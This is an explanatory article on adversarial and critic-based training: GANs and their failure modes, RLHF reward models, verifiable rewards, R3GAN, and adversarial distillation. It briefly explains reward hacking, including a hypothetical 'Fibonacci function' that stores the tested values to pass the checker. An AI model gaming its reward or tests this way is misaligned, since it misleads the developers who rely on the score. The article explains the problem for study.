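# Training one model against another: generators and critics from GANs and self-play to language models

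## What does it mean to train one model against another?

Training one model against another is a family of machine-learning methods that use two models. The first, called the generator, produces something, such as an image, a move in a game or an answer to a question. The second attacks or scores that output, or competes with the generator, and its response is used to train the generator. A critic is any model whose assessment of the output helps to train the generator. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the best-known early example, the generative adversarial network, or GAN, and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. In a GAN, one network generates samples, typically images, while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves use a related approach, as do several methods for training language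 models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

### Losses, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training it requires a loss, a single number that is high when the network's output is bad and low when it is good. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. This is straightforward for a network that labels photographs, because each training photograph comes with its correct label and the loss measures how little probability the network gave that label.

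Reinforcement learning is used when there is no correct answer to copy, only a score for what the model did. The score is called the reward, and the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the current temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first, the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random.

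A policy gradient is the rule that improves such a model. In its basic form, the change to the parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more likely, and $\Psi$ is a number for how well the action turned out. Suppose the room is at 67°F and an untrained policy turns the heater on with probability 0.50. It happens to do so, the room reaches 69°F and the reward is 1. If the policy has a single parameter, which the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a probability, then an update with step size 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.62. A second success raises it to 0.71. Had the heater stayed off, the reward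 would have been 0 and the parameter would not have moved.

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so it can come from any source, including a person or a program that has no gradient. But it only measures how good an action was, not which action would have been better, so the policy has to find that out by repeated trial. A GAN's second network gives the first more information because it is differentiable. The training program can follow the gradient back through it and calculate, pixel by pixel, which change to an image would have improved its rating.

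### Why use a second model at all?

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the score. "Within 2 degrees of 70°F" takes one line of code, but there is no formula for a good summary. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote, and *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes it as a rough proxy for the quality people care about. The same difficulty arises outside language. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023), which studies simulated control tasks, calls the design of reward functions a major obstacle and adds that even experts can find it hard to describe the behaviour they want. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, and a second model can learn a score from their choices.

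A score that somebody can write down has a different weakness, which is that it may stop being informative as the generator improves. An example is *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and university partners for training language models on mathematics. For each question, the generator writes 16 answers. An answer gets a reward of +1 if its final result matches the known one and −1 if it does not. The training program then subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, takes the place of $\Psi$. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing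 to the update. The same happens if all 16 are wrong.

The score is still accurate in such a case, but it no longer distinguishes between answers. *DAPO* found that the number of questions with only correct answers kept growing during training. It therefore discards questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. This filter was the last of several changes, and adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 42 to 50 per cent. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) applies the same filter, then fills the gaps in the batch with the remaining questions, starting with those the model answers correctly most often.

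Filtering directs computation to where it still helps, but it does not make any question harder. A second model can make the task harder as the generator improves. In a game, an opponent that improves alongside the generator keeps the outcome uncertain. Similarly, a network that has learned to spot the generator's earlier fake images sets a new standard for later ones. This changing standard may not lead the generator towards anything worthwhile.

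### Three things that researchers call a critic

People use the word "critic" for models with quite different jobs. The easiest way to tell them apart is to check whether a critic does better when the generator does worse.

A discriminator is a critic that learns to separate generated samples from real ones, so its loss falls when the fakes are easy to spot, which is when the generator's loss is high. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot adjust, so the training is better described as a game than as an ordinary optimisation problem. No single number has to fall as the models improve.

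In the Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, the network in the discriminator's position is called a critic because it isn't trained to classify, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains. It outputs a score instead, and only differences between its scores matter, according to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026). The phrase "a trainable loss function", from *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017), fits both the discriminator and the critic.

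In the "actor-critic" methods of reinforcement learning, the critic is not trained to make the actor fail. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that forecasts the reward still to come, or in Lambert's words, "How much reward remains from here?" Suppose a language model is halfway through a solution and the value function forecasts a reward of 0.8. The policy gradient uses the difference between the actual reward and this forecast, called the advantage, which is +0.2 if the finished solution earns 1 and −0.8 if it earns 0. The value function's own loss is the error of its forecast, so it does equally well by correctly predicting success or failure. When the forecast serves only as a baseline, as it does here, a poor one makes the policy updates noisier but does not bias the gradient. Other actor-critic methods adjust the policy toward whatever the value function rates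 highly, so a bad forecast can make the policy worse.

The remaining kind of critic judges quality. A reward model gives an output a score that it has learned from human preferences, a verifier assesses whether an output is correct, and a judge is a language model (or a person) that gives a verdict on one output or chooses between two. None of these critics gains from a bad output. A reward model's loss measures its disagreement with human choices, and a language model that acts as judge may get no training for the task beyond a page of instructions. But the generator's reward rises whenever the critic overrates its output, and training strengthens whatever produced the high rating. Raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure is known as reward hacking, and it can happen even when the critic is not trained to oppose the generator.

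*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains why the two models in a GAN conflict by recasting the GAN as a reinforcement-learning problem. The environment randomly shows either a real image or the generator's image, and gives a reward of 1 if the image was real and 0 if it was not. The generator's output cannot affect this reward. The critic, however, learns only from examples, and it assigns higher value to whatever features accompany reward. The generator moves towards those features, but no reward follows, so the critic lowers their value. Over many rounds, the two models push the same loss in opposite directions. A thermostat's actions can affect its reward because they warm the room, so its policy and value function can both improve without this conflict. On this account, the conflict depends less on how the critic is built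 than on whether the generator's actions can affect the reward.

### Scores from people and scores from programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's opinions into a reward. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, then learns scores $r$ that fit these choices, assuming that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. If the scores are equal, each output has an even chance of being preferred, and if one leads by a point, its chance is 73 per cent. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.31 when the preferred output leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The generator then writes outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a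 policy gradient makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. In the summarisation work described in OpenAI's post *learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors compared summaries, and the generator then went through a million rounds of writing a summary and receiving a score. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those from a model roughly nine times larger that had only imitated human writers, although pushing the score too high eventually made the summaries worse.

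Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually replaces the learned reward model with a checking program. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name in 2024, gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts the result in a marked box, and a short script extracts the result and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs it on a few inputs with known outputs, for instance checking that the tenth number is 55. A script that misreads an answer gives the wrong reward, so these set-ups need some preparation. *DAPO*, for example, used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was a whole number. The program also checks only the final answer or the tested outputs. A derivation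 full of mistakes that arrives at 77 earns the full reward, and so would a "Fibonacci function" that merely stored the tested values.

### What does the pair learn from that neither model controls?

RLVR needs only one model and a source of truth. At the opposite extreme, two models learn only from each other, with no source of truth. A generator and a critic trained this way can settle on any convention that satisfies both their training objectives, so their agreement is no evidence that the output is good. Most working systems fall between these extremes and differ in their outside check, a source of truth that neither model controls.

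Pfau and Vinyals point out that in both GANs and actor-critic methods, only the second model, the critic, has direct access to outside information. In GANs this information is real samples, and in actor-critic methods it is rewards. The generator receives only the critic's error signals, which can pass on what the critic has learned from the samples or rewards but also pass on its mistakes. This holds less strictly for the policy-gradient methods now common with language models, where the reward usually reaches the generator directly and a value function, if there is one, only adjusts that reward.

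The outside check can take different forms. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, the check was the rules of Go, which determine who won each finished game.

| Outside check | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples | A discriminator sees photographs alongside generated images | Which images are real |
| Game rules | AlphaGo Zero plays a game against itself to the end | Who won |
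| Program interpreter or proof checker | A computer runs a generated Fibonacci function on test inputs | Whether the output passes |
| Human labels | A contractor reads two summaries of the same post | Which one that person prefers |
| None | A language model grades another model's essay, with no reference answer | Nothing beyond the judge's own opinion |

The language model that acts as judge in the last row has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it did get outside information before the pair began training. But no more arrives while the pair is training, so nothing corrects it if the generator finds a kind of essay that the judge overrates.

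Some outside checks can also supply more verdicts than others. Rules and interpreters can give as many as the computing budget allows, whereas human labels are slow and cost money, so developers try to get more training out of each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Some new behaviours took about an hour of human time to teach. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and for the remainder the reward was based on a model's prediction of what a person would have chosen.

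## How does a discriminator teach an image generator, and why does the training go wrong?

The generator in a GAN starts from random numbers. It turns a list of them, usually written $z$, into an image $G(z)$. Different lists give different images, so the generator as a whole defines a probability distribution over images, $p_g$. Training aims to make $p_g$ match $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution that the training photographs came from. The discriminator takes an image $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is a photograph. In 2014, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, cast the two networks as players in a minimax game, in which one player minimises the quantity that the other maximises:

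$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is the average log probability that the discriminator gives to the right answer on photographs. The second is the same average on generated images. A discriminator that classifies everything correctly and with certainty reaches the highest possible value, 0. One that always outputs 0.5 gets $2\log 0.5 = -\log 4$, about −1.386.

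Training alternates between the two players. In each round, the training program does the following:

1. It generates a batch of images, takes an equally large batch of photographs, and moves the discriminator's parameters a little in the direction that raises $V$.
2. It generates a fresh batch of images, holds the discriminator fixed, and moves the generator's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the second term.

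The program can repeat step 1 several times before it goes on to step 2. Goodfellow and colleagues ran step 1 once per round, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take far too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit a finite set of photographs.

Step 2 uses no photographs, so the generator learns about them only through the discriminator's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, because the generator cannot copy pieces of the training images directly. Relying on this gradient also restricts the method to outputs that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. GANs for text need extra techniques because there are no small steps between one word and another.

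### What a perfect discriminator would teach

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. A particular image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the value of the game. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose that only two images exist, A and B. Half of the photographs are A and half are B, but the generator produces A 90 per cent of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 for A and 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for B. The generator makes too many As, so an A is more likely to be a fake. The value of the game is

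$$0.5\log 0.357 + 0.5\log 0.833 + 0.9\log 0.643 + 0.1\log 0.167 \approx -1.183$$

The generator can lower this value by producing B more often. When it produces each image 50 per cent of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both and the value is −1.386.

The same holds for any number of images. The proof substitutes $D^*$ into the game and rearranges the result in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Averaging the divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

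$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

The value of the game against the best discriminator is $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g)$. In the two-image example the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.102, and twice that accounts for the gap between −1.183 and $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$. The divergence is zero only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, so the generator's best strategy is to reproduce the distribution of the photographs. The two players are then at an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

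Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and each update adjusts the probabilities $p_g(x)$ directly. In practice, an update adjusts the network's parameters, each of which affects the probabilities of many images at once. They state that their proofs do not apply to real networks, but they consider the method worth trying because such networks perform well elsewhere.

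### Why a good discriminator can be a bad teacher

Early in training, the generator's images look nothing like photographs, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term of the game, $\log(1-D)$, then saturates, meaning that it hardly changes when the image does. If the discriminator computes its output as $D = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is its raw score for a generated image, the derivative of this term with respect to $a$ is $-D$. For an image with $D = 0.01$, the derivative is −0.01, so the worst images produce the smallest updates.

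The 2014 paper's remedy was to train the generator to minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. The derivative of this loss is $-(1-D)$, which is −0.99 for the same image, about 99 times as large as before. The equilibrium is unchanged, but the generator and discriminator no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and the Jensen–Shannon result no longer describes what the generator minimises.

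*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) found a more basic problem that is not limited to early training. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and so do generated images. If the two parts do not overlap, some discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its output is flat almost everywhere, so the generator gets no gradient to follow. In one experiment, a new discriminator trained against a frozen generator, and the gradient of the original loss shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. The replacement loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but the same analysis predicts that it produces unstable updates. The theory requires an optimal discriminator, but in practice a nearly optimal one may give the generator almost nothing to learn from, so developers had to decide by trial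 and error how much to train the discriminator.

### Older relatives of the GAN

Researchers had trained neural networks against each other well before 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues name predictability minimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s, as the most relevant precursor. In that method, one network encodes data as a set of numbers, and a second network tries to predict each number from the others. The predictor minimises its error and the encoder maximises it, which pushes the encoder towards numbers that are statistically independent. Their 2014 paper listed three differences between this method and GANs. Competition is the only training signal in a GAN rather than an addition to another task, the generator outputs a whole image whereas predictability minimisation compares single numbers, and a GAN is a minimax game rather than an optimisation problem.

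Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, rejects the last of these because one network does maximise what the other minimises. The description of predictability minimisation above supports this. He also argues that GANs are a special case of an earlier idea, artificial curiosity, in which a controller chooses actions, a world model predicts their effects, and the controller's reward is the model's error. This becomes a GAN if the only action is to output an image and the only effect is a 1 or a 0 for whether the image belongs to a given set. The two are mathematically related, but artificial curiosity was meant for agents exploring an environment, whereas a GAN only imitates a fixed collection of examples.

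Pfau and Vinyals recast the GAN as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the generator cannot affect the reward. Turning an ordinary actor-critic method into a GAN took a few changes. The actor must be blind, because it would simply copy the photograph if it could see it. The critic must use a discriminator's classification loss, and the actor's parameters must not be updated in rounds where the environment shows a photograph.

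The environment shows a photograph half of the time and gives a reward of 1 only then, so every generator receives 0.5 on average, whatever it produces. The true policy gradient is therefore always zero. The gradient that the generator follows arises because the critic wrongly treats features that accompany the reward as if they caused it, and this error makes the two opponents. Their conflict ends only when no feature distinguishes photographs from generated images. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that sees its whole situation always has an optimal policy that picks a single action. A GAN must instead end with a whole distribution of images, and an ordinary reward would not keep it from settling on one good image.

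The comparison is useful in practice because both fields had collected tricks for stabilising training, but some did not transfer. Actor-critic methods often store past actions and keep training the critic on them. Pfau and Vinyals tried this with old generated images, and their GAN failed to reproduce even simple distributions.

### Going round in circles

Even with a useful gradient at every step, two players can miss their equilibrium. The simplest demonstration uses one parameter for each player and the game $f(x,y) = xy$, where $x$ moves to lower the product and $y$ moves to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. With both players moving at the same time and a step size of 0.1, the updates are

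$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x$$

Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continue around the origin, completing a circuit about every 63 steps. They also drift outwards. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Here that factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the squared distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$ and the distance by a factor of about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the drift, but the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that even with infinitely small steps, the players would orbit the equilibrium forever at the same radius.

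No randomness is involved. Each player moves in the right direction given the other's current position, but by the time the move takes effect, the other player has moved too. People who play rock-paper-scissors by always choosing what would have beaten their opponent's last move cycle in the same way, and self-play in games can too.

The game $xy$ is closer to a real GAN than it looks. Gidel and colleagues derive it from a Wasserstein GAN in which both networks are linear functions. They then compare ways of stopping the rotation:

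- If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. The average of all the positions visited does converge to the equilibrium.
- With extrapolation, the players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the place where it lands, then return and apply those gradients from the original position. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. At a step size of 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value over 100 steps.

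Extrapolation requires two gradient calculations per step, while a variant that reuses the previous gradient requires only one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, these techniques improved two common quality measures by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method. This gain is modest, even though the techniques completely fix the toy game, so rotation is probably only part of what goes wrong in large networks.

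Cycling also occurs outside toy equations. In *Online Kernel based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Youn, Choe and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary GAN on points arranged in a two-dimensional grid. Throughout training, they recorded the discriminator's outputs on a fixed sample of the data, and they reduced each record to two coordinates. The resulting path looped repeatedly.

### Mode collapse

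A distribution of photographs has many modes, or clusters of similar images, such as one for each kind of animal. In mode collapse, the generator comes to produce only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen when the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator.

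The two-image example shows why. The discriminator gave A 0.357 and B 0.833. If it stays fixed, B is always better for the generator than A, so the generator's best response is to produce only B. Once the discriminator adapts, it outputs 1 for A and 0.333 for B, and the value of the game is −0.955, further from the ideal −1.386 than the −1.183 at the start. The generator's best response is now to produce only A. A generator that fully optimised against each discriminator in turn would keep switching between the two images and never produce both at the same time.

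This example assumes a perfect discriminator that responds late. Youn and colleagues argue that a discriminator's limited size makes the problem worse, and they compare it to someone playing whack-a-mole. When the generator starts producing a new kind of fake, a small discriminator must lose some accuracy on the old kinds to detect the new one, and the old kinds can then return. On this account, cycling and mode collapse have a common cause.

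Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a lack of variety, even without any cycling. Suppose a generator outputs only $m$ photographs, drawn at random from the full distribution, each equally often. Any one discriminator will give these images nearly the same average score as the full distribution, as with any random sample. A network with $p$ parameters can implement only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so once $m$ reaches roughly $p/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two averages agree to within $\epsilon$ for all of them. More training photographs do not help, because the limit comes from the number of parameters.

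The result weakens the reassurance offered by the theory of the perfect discriminator. Arora and colleagues show that for a standard bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and such a small collection is $\log 2$, the largest value it can take. A generator can therefore be nearly perfect by the measure that GANs minimise in practice while being as bad as possible by the one they minimise in theory. A discriminator that can do no better than guess is weak evidence that the generator has learned the distribution.

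The theorem shows only that such collapsed solutions exist, so training might still avoid them. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether it does by adapting the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half. Similarly, if a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether a person would call any pair the same image. If batches of size $s$ usually contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly $s^2$ distinct outputs.

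They first tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities:

- For DCGAN, a widely used design, about 400 faces were enough for an even chance of a duplicate. That suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less than the variety of the training set. With 640 faces the chance rose to 90 per cent.
- For ALI, a design with an additional network that maps images back to random numbers, it took about 1,000 faces, which suggests around a million distinct ones.

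Another GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, produced much more variety in some classes than in others. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, 100 for cats and trucks, and 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By the same rule, the generator could produce about 2,500 distinct images of cars.

The generators had not simply memorised photographs, since the nearest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates. The test cannot distinguish a generator with little variety from one that produces a single image 10 per cent of the time and is otherwise endlessly varied, though the second is also defective. In the most telling result, the variety of faces from DCGANs grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, as the theorem suggests, before it levelled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test, and it covers only one design.

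### Limiting the slope of the critic

Since many of these failures involve a discriminator that is flat where the generator needs guidance or changes abruptly from one place to the next, a natural remedy is to control how steep it can be. The Wasserstein GAN does this by changing the distance that the game measures. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$d_W(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\right|$$

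A 1-Lipschitz function's output never changes by more than the distance between its inputs, so the critic cannot jump from "fake" to "real" within a tiny region. Suppose all photographs sit at the point 0 on a line and all generated images at $\theta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than 0, so it does not indicate which way to move $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the generated images approach the photographs.

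The first Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit crudely, by clipping the critic's parameters to a fixed range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra loss that grows as the critic's slope departs from 1. This helped a great deal in practice, but *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analysed a simple example and found that neither clipping nor this penalty always leads to convergence, even when training starts close to the equilibrium. In the same example, training does converge with penalties that pull the slope towards 0. This is because a generator that already matches the data will stay there if the critic is flat, but a critic with a slope of 1 keeps pushing it away.

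The critic's finite size is also a problem for Wasserstein GANs. The Wasserstein distance is defined over all 1-Lipschitz functions, but a real critic covers only those its parameters can express. Arora and colleagues therefore apply their theorem to Wasserstein GANs too.

### R3GAN

By the early 2020s most image researchers had moved on to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. GANs had a reputation for being unreliable and needing many tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tried to show that a better loss makes most of the tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, combines a different loss with two gradient penalties.

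The loss is "relativistic", meaning that the discriminator scores a generated image relative to a photograph. If $s$ is its score for how real an image looks, its loss for a pair is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s(\text{photo})-s(\text{generated}))}\right)$$

and the generator tries to raise this quantity. The formula is the same as the loss of an RLHF reward model, with the photograph in place of the output that people preferred. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between fake and real, and it does not matter if they all cross at the same place. In the relativistic version, each photograph in effect sets its own boundary, so the generator cannot ignore whole groups of them. Earlier theoretical work that Huang and colleagues build on found that the relativistic loss has no bad local minima in which modes are missing.

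A good landscape does not guarantee that gradient steps find the way through it, and Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss alone sometimes fails to converge. Hence the two penalties, known as $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

The $R_1$ and $R_2$ penalties pull the slope of the discriminator towards zero, $R_1$ at photographs and $R_2$ at generated images, and $\gamma$ sets their strength. Huang and colleagues prove that training with either penalty converges locally, which means it will reach the equilibrium if the two networks start close enough to it and the steps are small enough.

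But real training starts far from the equilibrium, and this mattered in an experiment on StackedMNIST. Each image in this test set combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common kinds. $R_1$ alone suffices for the proof, but with only that penalty, training broke down early under both the ordinary loss and the relativistic one. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the ordinary GAN produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while the relativistic one produced them all.

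Image researchers usually compare generators by their Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained image classifier converts photographs and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of the two sets. Lower is better. R3GAN produces an image in one pass through the network, while the diffusion models in the comparison need many:

| Test set | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN compared | Best diffusion model compared |
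|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, faces at 256×256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200 passes) |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes at 32×32 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes at 64×64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79 passes) |

The table leaves out GANs such as StyleGAN-XL, which reached an FID of 1.52 on ImageNet with a discriminator built on a pretrained ImageNet classifier. FID also relies on such a classifier, so these models' scores overstate their image quality.

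Most of the improvement in quality came from the design of the networks. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN for faces, which had an FID of 7.52 after a short training run. Removing its tricks worsened the FID to 12.46, the new loss brought it to 11.65, and modern network components brought it to 7.05. The loss mattered mainly because it kept training stable enough to allow the other changes. On ImageNet, R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Its recall, which measures how much of the variety in the photographs a generator covers, was 0.59 against about 0.63. Huang and colleagues tested it only on small or narrow collections of images, not on generating pictures from any written description.

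### Adversarial losses as a late training stage

Large systems now mostly use the discriminator to help finish a model that has already learned by other means. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common uses. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and an adversarial loss helps train the decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. The other is distillation, which converts a diffusion model that needs dozens of steps into one that needs only one or a few.

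Starting from a trained model avoids the worst phase of GAN training, in which the fakes are so poor that the discriminator learns nothing that helps the generator. The approach has spread from still images to video and audio. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several systems that use it for video, and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies a relativistic loss, along with two other losses, to turn a pretrained audio model into a one-step generator. In *SeedVR2*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it to restore damaged or low-resolution video in one step, with about 16 billion parameters in the generator and discriminator together. Quality deteriorated after long training, such as 20,000 rounds, and they stabilized it with R3GAN's relativistic loss and an approximate form of its $R_2$ penalty, at a far larger scale than in R3GAN's own experiments.

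*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used an adversarial loss alone to turn SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. The one-step generator had a better FID than the original multi-step model, 11.03 against 19.29. The two models were much closer on automatic measures of human preference, scoring 28.58 and 28.33 on one of them.

Li and colleagues also found a newer version of an old failure. Their critic passes images through a frozen, pretrained vision network, randomly mixes the network's features, and scores the result with a small trainable part. Earlier designs drew the random mixing once and kept it. When Li and colleagues did the same, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, while the critic went on separating them from photographs with the same confidence. When they swapped in a new random mixing, the gap between the critic's average scores for real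 and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. The critic's judgement depended entirely on the one mixing it had trained with, and the generator had learned to correct mainly the errors that this mixing exposed. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Two standard remedies for overfitting in the critic, which alter the images before they reach it, barely helped (14.46 and 14.38).

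A one-step generator can also be trained without a discriminator or a teacher model. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a multi-step model by directly minimising a Fréchet distance between features of real and generated images. Before this training, such a model can score an FID of 290 when used in a single step. Afterwards it is competitive with other one-step generators. The features come from pretrained networks, as they do in *ROAD*, so both methods draw on what those networks learned from earlier data as well as on the photographs.

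Lin and colleagues tested what an adversarial loss contributes by continuing the training of DeCo, a diffusion model that generates pixels directly, in two ways. Both runs had the same starting point, data and number of steps. One kept only the original diffusion loss. The other added an adversarial loss with a small weight, applied only at the stages of denoising where the overall layout of the image is already clear. Adding the adversarial loss improved FID from 33.27 to 28.59. It also raised recall from 0.361 to 0.406, so the images became more varied, the opposite of mode collapse. A score for how well the images followed their prompts rose from 81.6 to 83.3.

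The gain came largely from fine texture. The original model's images were too smooth, with only 2.1 per cent of their measured power at the highest spatial frequencies. The adversarial loss raised this to 3.9 per cent. Sharpening the control's images with a filter until they had a similar amount of fine detail improved its FID only to 32.3, so the model had learned from the discriminator which details belong where. The adversarially trained model's images were no closer to the training set than before, which is evidence against memorisation.

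The same treatment did not work on SANA and PixArt-α, two models that generate latents. SANA's best FID came from a discriminator that judged the latents, but it was barely better than the control's (36.24 against 36.58), and recall fell from 0.340 to 0.325. When the discriminator judged the decoded pictures instead, FID worsened to 40.95 and recall fell to 0.219. PixArt-α's FID got worse in both setups. Lin and colleagues trace this to the frozen decoder between the model's output and the finished picture. In their test, small changes to PixArt-α's latents affected the picture's fine detail 3.5 to 11 times less than equal-sized changes made directly to the pixels.

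## Why did self-play work in Go and chess, and what did it leave unlearned?

In a board game, the rules determine the winner exactly, whereas a discriminator only estimates whether an image is real, so a generator can exploit the discriminator's mistakes. A program can also supply its own opponent through self-play, by playing against itself or an earlier version of itself.

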